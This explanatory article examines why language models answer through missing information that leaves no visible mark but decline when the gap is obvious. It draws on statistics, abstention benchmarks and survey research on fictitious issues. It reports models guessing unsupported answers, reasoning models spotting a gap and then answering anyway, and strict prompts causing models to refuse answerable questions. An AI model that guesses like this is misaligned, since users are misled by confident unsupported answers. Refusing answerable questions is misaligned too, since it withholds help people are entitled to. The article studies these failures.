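# Why AI models decline visible data gaps but answer through invisible ones

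## Two kinds of missing information

People often ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer a question from a table, a document or a set of records. When the material lacks the necessary information, the model can answer anyway, or it can *decline* (abstain) by telling the user that the material does not settle the question. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines it as the refusal to answer a query. The survey also allows for partial abstention, such as a reply that opens with a refusal and ends with a guess.

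A model's response to missing data seems to depend on whether the gap is visible. A model asked for a value from a blank column will often reply that the value is missing, but it will often just answer the same sort of question about a table that looks complete but holds only some of the cases.

A *visible gap* is missing information that leaves a mark in the input, such as a blank cell, an absent field or an error message. An *invisible gap* leaves no mark, so a reader can find it only by thinking about the *data-generating process*, the chain of events that determined which cases and values ended up in the data.

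### One survey, two tables

Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 patients a form asking whether their treatment helped. Four hundred reply, and 320 of them say yes. The clinic could store the result in either of two ways.

| | Full table | Short table |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 1,000 | 400 |
| "Yes" | 320 | 320 |
| "No" | 80 | 80 |
| Blank | 600 | 0 |
| Note above the table | none | "Forms sent: 1,000" |

Suppose someone now asks what share of all 1,000 patients benefited. The two tables carry the same information on this question: from either one, a reader can work out that 320 patients said yes, 80 said no and 600 did not respond, but not how those 600 fared. The tempting answer is 320 out of 400, or 80%. A reader of the full table has to ignore 600 blanks to reach it. With the short table, it takes one division on a column with no blanks, and the only hint of trouble is a number in a note that isn't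 labelled as a problem.

If *q* is the share of silent patients who benefited, the share of all patients who benefited is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × *q*, or 0.32 + 0.6*q*. Since *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, the total could be anything from 32% to 92%. It is 80% only if the silent patients benefited at the same rate as those who replied. If just 10% of them benefited, the total is 380 patients, or 38%. The clinic would receive the same 400 replies and file the same table in either case, so even a careful reader couldn't tell from the table whether the total was 80% or 38%.

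### When data settle a question

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and stated assumptions allow only one value for it. The same test applies to causal quantities, such as how many patients would have recovered untreated. Here, the replies show that exactly 80% of replying patients benefited, but they don't determine the share of all patients who benefited. A model that refused to give the 80% figure would make a *false decline*, which is declining a question that the given information settles.

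The economist Charles Manski generalized the clinic calculation. His *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) splits any population average into an observed part and a missing part, then lets the missing part take every possible value. The width of the resulting interval is the missing share times the range of possible answers. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) derives the same interval for customer ratings. If a firm hears from 40% of its customers on a five-star scale, the formula can narrow the true average only to an interval 2.4 stars wide.

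These intervals also occur in real surveys with much better response rates. In *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, Horowitz and Manski (1995) used a long-running American survey of young people to ask what share had a job in 1991. The survey had sought 6,812 people and had an employment status for 5,556, of whom 4,332 (78.0%) were employed. Depending on how many of the rest had jobs, the true share could be anywhere from 63.6% to 82.1%.

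The people without an answer fell into two groups. In the first, 555 people had given an interview in the first year but supplied no employment status in 1991. The other 701 had never given an interview. Horowitz and Manski remark that researchers using the later years often compute nonresponse only among people who took part in the first year. Doing so narrows the range to between 70.9% and 80.0%, but this range describes a smaller population that excludes the 701 people who were never interviewed.

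A bigger sample would not have narrowed the 1991 range much. Sampling error made each end uncertain by only about one percentage point, while the range itself was 18 points wide. If the clinic sent out 100,000 forms and got the same pattern of replies, the answer would still be 32% to 92%. Only a higher response rate, or an assumption about the patients who didn't reply, can narrow that range.

Stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. For example, the employment survey's publishers supply weights meant to correct for nonresponse, and applying them raises the estimated employment rate from 78.0% to 79.6%. Horowitz and Manski calculate that the weighted figure implies an employment rate of 86.7% among people who did not respond. A 1994 analysis by MaCurdy, Gritz and Mroz had instead suggested that employment was lower among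 people who dropped out than among those who stayed. Anyone who used the weights was assuming higher employment among nonrespondents, probably without ever having seen that assumption written down.

### Names for what is missing

Database researchers classify gaps by the form they take in the data. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) lists 35 types of error and warning sign, and three of them matter here. An *explicit missing value* is an empty cell. A *disguised missing value* is a placeholder that passes for real data, such as the tax number 12 345 678 901 entered for an employee who hadn't supplied one. A *missing row* ("missing tuple" in the catalogue) is a record that should exist but doesn't.

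The clinic's full table has 600 explicit missing values, and its short table has 600 missing rows. If a clerk had typed "no" for every patient who didn't answer, the full table would contain 600 disguised missing values, and a careless reader would calculate 32% instead of 80%.

Bhadauria and colleagues note that examining a table will not usually reveal its missing rows. Finding them takes an outside source or some prior expectation of what the table should contain. They add that an imbalanced table may be accurate. For example, breast cancer datasets contain few men because few men get breast cancer. They therefore class bias as a warning sign that calls for judgement, not as an error in itself.

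Statisticians sort gaps by cause instead. Their vocabulary goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which examined when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused the data to be missing. The standard scheme now has three categories, though *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that Rubin's paper did not yet contain the term for the first. The clinic can illustrate all three.

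Data are *missing completely at random* if every case had the same chance of going missing. Perhaps everyone replied, but the post lost 600 envelopes at random. The 400 replies that arrived are then a fair sample, and 80% is a good estimate.

Data are *missing at random*, a confusing name for a weaker condition, if the chance of going missing depends only on things the analyst can observe. Suppose the clinic knows every patient's age. Of 500 patients under 60, 300 replied and 270 said yes, which is 90%. Of 500 older patients, 100 replied and 50 said yes, which is 50%. That adds up to the same 400 replies and the same 320 yeses. If replying had nothing to do with the outcome *within* each age group, the right estimate is the average of 90% and 50%, or 70%. The figure of 80% is too high because younger patients both did better and wrote back more. (This correction needs the ages of the silent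 patients. The full table has room for them, while the short table would need a longer note. Two such tables match in information only as long as the blank rows hold nothing else of use.)

Data are *missing not at random* if the chance of a value going missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything observed. For example, if patients whose treatment failed were less likely to write back, the true share is below 80%, but we can't tell from the replies how far below. This is common. Chen and colleagues cite studies finding that the lowest and highest earners were the least likely to report their earnings, and others finding that customers with extreme opinions were the most likely to post a review.

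The two vocabularies describe separate properties of a gap, its visibility and its cause. A blank cell is visible whether the post lost the form or the patient was too disappointed to fill it in, and a missing row is equally hard to see in both cases. The statistical terms apply to missing rows as well as blank cells. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of Stef van Buuren's online textbook on missing data, counts the people whom a random sample happened to skip as missing completely at random. How wrong the 80% is depends entirely on the cause of the gap, not its form. So a model that declined at every blank cell and answered whenever it met none would be responding to something unrelated to the size of the error.

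A visible gap can also easily become an invisible one, because deleting the incomplete rows of the full table produces the short table. Chen and colleagues cite a 2017 count by Abrevaya and Donald in which nearly 40% of papers in top economics journals reported missing data, and about 70% of those dropped observations because of it.

### Visibility comes in degrees

Many real gaps are less obvious than a blank cell but can still be detected from the rest of the table. *Missing values*, a chapter of the programming textbook *R for Data Science*, gives the example of a table of quarterly stock prices with two gaps. The price for the last quarter of 2020 is an empty cell, which the chapter calls "the presence of an absence". The first quarter of 2021 has no row, but a reader can still notice that the column of quarters (1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4) skips from 4 to 2. Giving each quarter its own column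 turns this second gap into an empty cell too.

Skipped numbers would also reveal the gap at the clinic. If the short table kept each patient's original number from 1 to 1,000, a reader would see at a glance that many were missing. A footnote such as "returned forms only" is a weaker clue because it states which forms were included but not how many were left out. The note "Forms sent: 1,000" gives the original total, but the reader has to subtract the number of rows to find how many are missing. Sometimes the clue is in another file. *Missing values* compares a table of flights with a register of aircraft and finds 722 planes that are not in the register, a gap that neither table shows on its own.

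Removing the note as well creates a different and worse kind of problem. *Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results*, a 2015 database paper, distinguishes *known unknowns*, which are missing values in records that an analyst knows exist, from *unknown unknowns*, where the analyst knows neither how many records are missing nor what they contain. Without the note, the clinic's 600 silent patients are unknown unknowns. Even the range of 32% to 92% can't be calculated, because that requires the response rate. The only remaining clue is the general knowledge that people tend not to return forms.

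### Gaps in the data and gaps in the model

Both of the clinic's gaps differ from a gap in what a model has learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Someone who knows Kalai could supply the correct date, as could a model with better training data or a search tool. But nobody can work out the clinic's missing share from its table, however much they know about medicine or statistics.

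A rough test for telling the two apart is whether a perfectly informed expert in the field could answer from the same input. If so, the gap is in the model, but if the expert would also have to ask for more data, the gap is in the input. Wen and colleagues make a similar distinction in their framework, which scores whether a query is answerable separately from the model's confidence in its response. They add that answerability is hard to capture through confidence. The clinic example suggests why, since a model could be rightly confident in its arithmetic even though the data didn't support 80% as an answer about all 1,000 patients.

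Much of the research on models that guess concerns information missing from the model, so the distinction matters when reading it. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. That result concerns facts with no pattern to learn from, so it does not predict what a model will do with 400 tidy rows of data.

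### How developers train and score a model

Developers build a language model in stages, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. In *pretraining*, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other content and gradually learns their patterns. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing a text but is not yet an assistant. *Post-training* includes supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples, usually called *instruction tuning* when the examples pair requests with good responses. It also includes *reinforcement learning*, in which the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human preferences between responses or from an automatic check, such as a program that verifies the answer to a maths problem. Wen and colleagues (2024) found no research on abstention at the pretraining stage, so the methods in their survey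 start with fine-tuning.

Researchers measure a model by running it on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the replies. The most common rule is binary. A correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) finds the same in four other widely used tests. On a question with four options, a blind guess scores a quarter of a point on average, while declining scores zero. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) makes the general point that a guess under binary marking never scores worse than an abstention.

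Ravikumar proposes a different score, which records correct, wrong and abstained replies separately. Kalai and colleagues would subtract points for errors and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and declining scores zero, a model raises its expected score by answering only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Benchmarks built to study declining also need a way to decide what counts as a decline. AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets by Kirichenko and colleagues, uses a second language model as the judge. According to *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, the judge first classifies each reply as an abstention or an answer, then marks the answers for correctness. *Recall* is the share of unanswerable questions that the tested model declined, and *precision* is the share of its declines that were warranted.

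The choice of grader can change the results. Moon tested two graders against carefully checked labels for 240 replies. A language model agreed with the labels 97.1% of the time. A fixed rule, which matched answers to a list and searched each reply's first sentence for an abstention phrase, agreed 83.8% of the time.

The clinic question would be awkward to mark under any of these schemes. If the answer key says 80%, a model that correctly declines gets no credit, while a model that replies "80%" fails if the key says "cannot be determined". The most useful correct reply, "somewhere between 32% and 92%", is neither a plain answer nor a plain refusal, so a judge with only those two categories has to choose one that doesn't fit.

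## How models respond to each kind of gap

Benchmarks usually sort unanswerable questions by why they have no answer, not by whether the gap is visible. The evidence that models respond differently to visible and invisible gaps is therefore partly indirect. The most direct evidence comes from video rather than tables.

### Results by type of question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. It sorted the unanswerable questions into six types. Some have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, call for a subjective judgement, or concern facts that may have changed since the model's training. In the fifth type, the user's intent is unclear, such as a question about when "we" last missed a tournament that doesn't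 name the team. The sixth type, *underspecified context*, is closest to the clinic's problem. For example, a question about how much medicine to give a dog might include the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

On average, the models declined between 43% and 71% of the unanswerable questions, and on most datasets they rarely declined a question they could have answered. Size made little difference. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters declined 66%, and one with 405 billion declined 68%. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the smaller Llama declined 95% of questions about changed facts, 82% of those with unclear intent, 79% of those with unknown answers, 73% of subjective ones, 69% of those with missing context and 53% of those with a false premise.

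Some of the missing-context questions have very obvious gaps. To make them, the researchers took maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question, leaving something like "How much did she spend altogether?" with no story attached. The small Llama declined 91% of these when they came from a school maths test, but only 53% when they came from a graduate-level science test. In a medical dataset treated the same way, with all the patient's details removed, some models declined almost nothing. An obvious gap doesn't guarantee a decline, then. (The school maths questions were open-ended, while the science and medical ones came with a list of possible answers.)

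Newer models have replaced all of those tested in 2025. *TIAR* includes a later run on three of their successors. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists the results for five of the datasets on its page *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* and companion pages. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined.

| Why the question has no answer | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
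|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 95.7 | 100 | 82.6 |
| Missing or ambiguous context (questions about stereotypes) | 84.3 | 100 | 96.1 |
| Maths problem altered so that it has no answer | 67.9 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| False premise | 59.3 | 55.6 | 66.7 |
| Answer may have changed since training | 35.7 | 73.2 | 19.6 |

The samples seem to be small (67.9%, for example, is 36 out of 53), so differences of a few points mean little. The bottom row may also be misleading. The original benchmark counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed between October and December 2024. If the later run kept those labels, newer models may have learned the new answers.

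In the maths row, these three models got at least 95% of the answerable problems right and never declined one, yet they answered about a third of the altered ones. They answered a much smaller share of the questions whose answer nobody knows. This roughly fits the idea that models respond to how a question looks, since an altered maths problem still looks like a maths problem. But the datasets also differ in subject, difficulty and wording, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of visibility.

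### The same question with different video frames

Isolating the effect of the gap requires changing the gap while keeping the question fixed. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Each model received a few still frames from a video and had to identify which of two actions came first, or answer "unclear".

In one episode, someone opens a notebook and turns on a lamp. Four frames show the notebook closed and the lamp off at the start, then the notebook open and the lamp on at the end. The frames show that both actions happened but not which came first, so they fit two different histories, as the clinic's 400 replies did. The model Qwen3-VL-32B answered that the lamp came first, but two extra frames from the middle of the video show that the notebook was opened first.

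The benchmark has 579 such episodes, and each comes with four sets of frames:

- four frames that include the moments settling the order
- four frames that leave those moments out
- the uninformative four plus the two frames that settle the order
- the uninformative four plus two frames that don't help.

The first two sets are the same size, as are the last two, so a model can't tell the sets in either pair apart by counting frames. Feng and colleagues also asked every question twice with the answer letters swapped, so that a habit of picking "A" wouldn't raise a model's score. At least two people checked the labels for every set.

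Of the 2,316 sets, 1,127 don't establish the order of the two actions. In 277 of these, the frames establish neither action. In 240, they establish only one. In the remaining 610, they establish both actions but not which came first.

The researchers tested sixteen set-ups of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, and three closed models, available only through their developers' services. Four of the open set-ups and all three closed models reasoned at length before answering, which developers often call thinking. The table shows a selection. The first column of figures gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when the frames settled the order, and the other three give the percentage correctly declined when they didn't.

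| Model | Order settled | Neither action shown | One action shown | Both shown, order open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9 | 50.0 | 1.5 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.9 | 66.6 | 22.7 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.6 | 74.4 | 6.5 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 93.3 | 79.6 | 52.1 | 69.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 56.6 | 86.8 | 64.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.0 | 91.0 | 50.8 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking | 95.0 | 91.5 | 81.7 | 80.2 |
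| Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 96.8 | 98.2 | 91.5 | 88.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | 97.7 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 96.1 |

Every model declined most often when the frames showed neither action. When the frames showed something relevant, most open models usually named an order. MiniCPM was the most extreme case. It identified the order almost perfectly when the frames made it clear, but declined only 1.5% of the time when they showed only one of the two actions.

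Most examples of each type came from different episodes, so the drop could reflect harder videos. To rule this out, Feng and colleagues built 1,053 more four-frame sets for 400 of the episodes, keeping the episode and question the same and changing only which actions the frames established. When the frames showed one action instead of neither, the rate at which models correctly declined to answer fell by 19 to 75 percentage points in fifteen of the sixteen set-ups with open models. The exception, LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, hardly ever declined anyway. For the closed models, the rate fell by only 4 to 9 points.

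Thinking does not fully explain that difference. All the closed models used it and most of the open ones didn't, but the four open set-ups that used it still fell by 19 to 44 points.

Models answered through these gaps more accurately than chance. Across thirteen open set-ups, counting only cases where a model picked the same action under both letterings, the picks matched the true order in 58% to 84% of episodes. The match was roughly half when models saw the written descriptions without the frames, so the frames did contain hints about the order. Models also tended to put the visible action first, which was right only about half the time.

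### How far video frames can stand in for tables

Frame sets with "neither action shown" only approximate a visible gap, because they have no blank cell. They also lack more of the relevant information than the other sets, so a model might decline because more is missing, not because the gap is easier to see.

One detail suggests that visibility matters. In 28 of the episodes where the standard four frames establish neither action, at least one of the objects in the question never appears. Fourteen of the sixteen open set-ups declined 88% to 96% of the time in these cases. Among cases where the object was in view, most models still declined less often with one action shown than with neither, but the difference was smaller.

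Frames that show both actions but not their order come closest to an invisible gap. Both actions are visible, so to notice that something is missing, a viewer has to think about what the camera might have recorded between one frame and the next. If invisibility were all that mattered, models should do worst on these frames. Six open set-ups did significantly worse on them than on frames showing one action, but six others did significantly better. A missing action that no one has flagged seems about as easy to overlook as a missing order.

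Feng and colleagues also made the test easier by warning every model about the gap. They told each model that it was seeing sampled frames and not a complete recording, that neither action was guaranteed to have happened, and that it should answer "unclear" unless the images established the order. The clinic's short table comes with no such warning, so a model that passes this test might still fail on the table.

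The pattern varies greatly between models. The three closed models correctly declined on 91% to 97% of all the insufficient sets. So some models mostly avoid answering through less visible gaps, at least on this task and with these instructions.

### Answering after reporting the gap

Feng and colleagues also asked eight of the open set-ups, in separate queries, whether the frames established each action. They could then pick out cases where a model had correctly reported that one action was missing, and check what it did when asked for the order of the two actions.

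Of the six models tested without thinking, five named an order anyway in 69% to 100% of these cases, and the sixth, Gemma 4, did so in 43%. With thinking switched on, Qwen3.8-27B's rate fell from 69% to 13%. For Qwen3-VL-32B, whose thinking version is a separate release, the rate fell from 98% to 42%.

The two questions came in separate queries, so a model had no earlier reply to contradict. The result shows that it could detect the missing action when asked about it directly, but it may not have detected the gap while naming an order.

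Stricter wording did not solve the problem either. The most explicit instructions raised Gemma 4's correct declines from 68% to 94.5%, but mostly by making it decline whether or not a set settled the order. Its accuracy on sets that did settle the order fell from 57% to 19%.

### Other tests of recent models

Work on robots has found a similar contrast. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six models a photograph of a scene and an instruction that a robot should not simply carry out. The models declined most often, 41.3% of the time, when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, such as a rubber duck on a table without one. When several objects fitted the description, as with "the wooden block" on a table with several blocks, they declined 2.6% of the time and usually picked one.

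A missing object is easy to notice, while an ambiguous instruction looks normal until someone counts the blocks. The stakes also differ, since handing over the wrong block may do no harm, but a request for a missing duck is impossible to fulfill.

Adding an explicit policy on when to decline raised GPT-5.4 Mini's overall rate of declining from about 15% to 88%. Since every instruction in the benchmark should have been declined, the benchmark doesn't measure how many reasonable instructions the model would now refuse.

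Closed models don't always do as well as they did on the video test. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight closed models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with "I abstain from answering" as an option. They then replaced the correct answer with another wrong answer. The new list looked as complete as the original, with no visible sign that the correct answer was missing.

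On average, the models abstained only 5 percentage points more often after the swap. The increase was statistically clear for just two, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each. Abstention rates when the right answer was available varied far more across models, from 0% to 63%. Raw abstention rates would therefore have made the model that abstained most often look best at recognizing when the right answer was missing.

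In the Arctic test, however, a model can spot the missing answer only if it has enough knowledge of Arctic science to reject the other options. A failure may therefore reflect a gap in the model's knowledge as well as the invisible gap in the data. In the video test, the frames and instructions contained everything needed to see that the order was undetermined.

The instructions may account for some of the closed models' success there. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that three vision-language models almost never abstained on unanswerable questions under standard prompts. A strongly worded instruction to abstain helped all three, but none got above 75.7%.

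### Does longer reasoning help?

AbstentionBench and EvOrderBench seem to reach different conclusions about reasoning. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for long reasoning with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. With reasoning training, the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer fell from 66% to 46% in one pair and from 71% to 43% in the other, an average drop of 24 points. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question, then gave a definite answer.

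Changing how long models reasoned before answering didn't help much. When Kirichenko and colleagues let one of these models reason for up to 4,096 *tokens* (word fragments) instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but it declined no more often, and sometimes less. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. On the graduate-level science questions, it declined 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

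Later studies of text models had mostly similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions were much worse at declining than at answering, but the ordinary versions had no such shortfall. The reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but carried on. Yeke and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 models decline less, and *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that stronger reasoning models are not consistently better on unanswerable questions.

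On the video test, though, thinking helped all four open models that Feng and colleagues tested with and without it. It raised correct declines by 27 to 46 points when the frames showed only one of the two actions, and by 13 to 56 points when they showed both but not their order. Accuracy also rose on the answerable sets, and false declines increased by at most 4 points. In two of the four comparisons, the researchers switched thinking on in the same model, so differences in training can't explain those gains.

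Feng and colleagues suggest that the reason may be their instructions, which stated exactly what an answer required and so gave the models something definite to check as they reasoned. That seems plausible, but a general warning is evidently not enough, because Tsvilodub and colleagues also told their models that information might be missing and to abstain if it was, and the reasoning versions still did poorly.

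The baselines also differed. On the video test, models without thinking had to reply with only a single label, so the test compared some reasoning with almost none. The ordinary models in AbstentionBench could write out their working before answering, and even the shortest setting in the length experiment allowed 512 tokens. Both sets of results could hold if a little reasoning helps a model notice a gap but much more adds nothing or makes things worse.

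The harm may come from what developers reward during training rather than from reasoning itself. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that binary marking favours guessing in training just as it does on a benchmark. They instead gave partial credit for declining to answer and still gave none for errors.

Errors on a hard maths competition fell from 79.1% to 8.9% when a decline was worth 0.8 of a correct answer and the training method was designed to stop the model from declining everything. Correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Those problems all have answers, so the experiment concerns gaps in the model, but Tsvilodub and colleagues got a similar result with missing information. They penalised reasoning that continued after the model had worked out whether anything was missing, which improved its declining by 14.7% on average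 and shortened its reasoning by 44%. They drew the training and test questions from the same two benchmarks, so it is less clear how well the improvement would transfer to other questions.

Reasoning can also lead a model to a bad argument for answering. In some of the extra video sets, the first frame already shows the result of one action, such as a green piece lying on the table. The piece might have been there before the recording began, so the frames don't establish that anyone placed it during the video. Qwen3.8-27B reasoned that green must have come before red because green was in the first frame and red wasn't. Thinking lowered its rate of correct declines on these sets from 43% to 24%, but raised it from 69% to 81% on the other sets that showed a single action.

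## The view that question format and scoring produce the answers

One explanation of why models answer through gaps is the format and scoring of the questions, with the gaps themselves playing little part. On this view, a respondent answers because the question asks for an answer and because answering is rewarded, or at least not penalized. Survey researchers developed the idea about question format decades before language models existed, when they found that people would give opinions on fictitious laws. The idea about scoring comes from exams, and Kalai and colleagues have developed it into a theory of why language models guess.

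### Opinions on imaginary laws

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed a study in which interviewers repeatedly asked the same Americans the same political questions between 1956 and 1960. On some issues, a substantial minority gave answers that bore no relation to their earlier ones. Converse called these *non-attitudes*. He argued that people picked an option more or less at random, as if flipping a coin, because they were expected to choose and didn't want to look ignorant.

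Unstable answers are weak evidence for this, since people do change their minds. A cleaner test is to ask about something on which nobody can have an opinion. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, describe the two studies that established the method, both from 1980. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and around a third took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about two bills, on agricultural trade and monetary control, that were real but so obscure that almost nobody could have heard of them. Again, around a third took a side. (An older story had 70% of the public taking a position on a "Metallic Metals Act". Schuman and Presser concluded that it was apocryphal.)

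Both teams also gave some respondents a *no-opinion filter*, which invited them to say they had no opinion before they heard the question about the bill. Among these respondents, the share taking a side was about a tenth, down from about a third without the filter. The bills were the same and the respondents came from the same population, so more than two thirds of the opinions seem to have been given only because respondents weren't invited to decline. This is probably the best evidence for the format view.

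Survey researchers use the word "filter" for two different things. A *full filter* is a separate question that comes first, such as whether the person has an opinion on the bill at all, and only people who say yes go on to the main question. The weaker version simply adds "don't know" to the list of answers, next to "favour" and "oppose". A full filter lets people bow out before they have seen anything to choose from. With an offered option, they see "don't know" alongside answers that look more helpful. The "unclear" answer in the video test was an offered option, and most popular AI benchmarks have neither kind of filter. (Filters have critics too, notably the psychologist Jon Krosnick, who argues that they give people with real opinions an easy way out.)

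Sturgis and Smith ran their version in Britain in 2006. Interviewers approached ten people in each of 210 constituencies and asked about either a Monetary Control Bill or an Agricultural Trade Bill, both fictitious this time. They said that Parliament was considering the bill and showed a card with five answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". The card didn't include "don't know", but the interviewers recorded it if people volunteered it.

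Only 15% took a side on the monetary bill and 11% on the agricultural one, well below the American figure of a third. Sturgis and Smith suspect that the middle answer on the card, "neither support nor oppose", explains much of the difference. Between a fifth and a quarter of people chose it, perhaps to express uncertainty without admitting ignorance. Including them, about 35% placed themselves somewhere on the scale, close to the American figure. Offering a middle answer may therefore have had much the same effect as a filter, though the studies also differed in country, decade and style of interview.

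The same figures show a limit to the format view. A forced-choice question raises the rate of empty answers a good deal, but even without any filter, around two thirds of people volunteered that they didn't know or had never heard of the bill.

The coin-flip idea has held up less well than the filter results. In the British survey, Labour supporters were more likely than others to back the agricultural bill, and Sturgis and Smith think they took it to be about aid and debt relief for poor countries. Schuman and Presser had already noticed that respondents' asides made sense only if the respondents had guessed what the bill was about. Respondents worked out a plausible meaning and sincerely answered the question as they understood it. The vision-language models in the video test weren't choosing at random either, since their unsupported picks matched the true order more often than chance.

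People who knew more about politics were less likely to have a view on the agricultural bill, but people who described themselves as interested in politics were much more likely to have one. Each step up the interest scale raised the odds of giving an opinion by around 150%. The effect was stronger when the interviewer asked about interest first, so that people who had just claimed to follow politics then had to live up to it. In the American studies, less educated people gave more opinions on the unfamiliar bills, but that difference disappeared when there was a filter. These results suggest that social pressure and question format affect whether people answer, while their guess about the meaning affects what they say.

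### When the question supplies the answer

Opinion questions are an imperfect comparison because they have no right answer. Psychologists who study witness interviews have tested a closer equivalent by asking people about information that exists but that they never received.

Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2001), in *Interviewing children and adults*, told two short stories to 128 children aged five to nine and 23 adults, and asked them questions about the stories. Only half the questions could be answered from the stories. Both the answerable and the unanswerable questions were split evenly between closed ones, which needed only a yes or no, and open ones, which began with a word such as "what" or "where". Both children and adults generally said they didn't know when an unanswerable question was open, but tended to speculate when it was closed.

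A story doesn't mark what it leaves out, so these gaps are more like the clinic's missing rows than a blank cell. The result for open questions is encouraging because people can evidently notice an unmarked gap and report it. The lack of marking may also explain why closed questions go wrong. Answering "what colour was the car?" when the story never mentions the colour requires inventing one, whereas "was the car red?" already contains everything needed for a reply. *She Wanted to Know the Full Story* (2019), a study of how children see the two kinds of question, notes that people can answer any forced-choice question by picking an option, even if none is correct. The Arctic science test had this structure, and most models kept picking an option.

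The clinic's question, "What share of all 1,000 patients benefited?", is grammatically open. The short table makes it work like a closed question because dividing two numbers gives a candidate answer of 80%, whereas a blank column gives none. So on the format view, models treat visible and invisible gaps differently because a table that looks complete works like a list of options. I think this is the most interesting version of the view, but it stretches "format" to include the data as well as the question, which makes it hard to distinguish from the view that models take whichever acceptable answer is easiest to find.

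Interviewers often tell child witnesses at the start that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. Models can similarly be instructed to abstain when the evidence is missing, and this can work well when the gap is obvious. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested some older models on 50 questions. With such an instruction alone, GPT-4o answered none of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered.

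Models often answer even when they are allowed to decline, though. The video test included a warning and an "unclear" option, and most of the open models still named an order when the frames showed something relevant. If format explains those answers, it must be the format of the questions the models were trained on.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students in an exam. A student who doesn't know an answer might earn points by bluffing but gets nothing for leaving the question blank. They argue that developers evaluate models almost entirely with exams scored this way, so models are always in "test-taking" mode.

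The argument rests on a short calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect to score

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

if it answers. That is better than the 0 it would get for declining only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The table shows the resulting threshold for several penalties, along with what a model should expect from an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

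| Penalty for a wrong answer (*L*) | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 4 | 80% | −1.0 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |
| 100 | 99% | −39.4 |

With no penalty, the threshold is zero and guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove a slightly stronger result for binary marking. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answer keys, at least one response must have some chance of being marked right, so abstaining is never the best response. The proof makes no assumption about how the model works, so it also applies to a model with a search engine, which still has a higher expected score if it guesses when a search finds nothing.

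They propose printing the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), which is the same rule solved for the penalty. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams already work this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. The prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) set penalties as high as 100 points, at which a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure.

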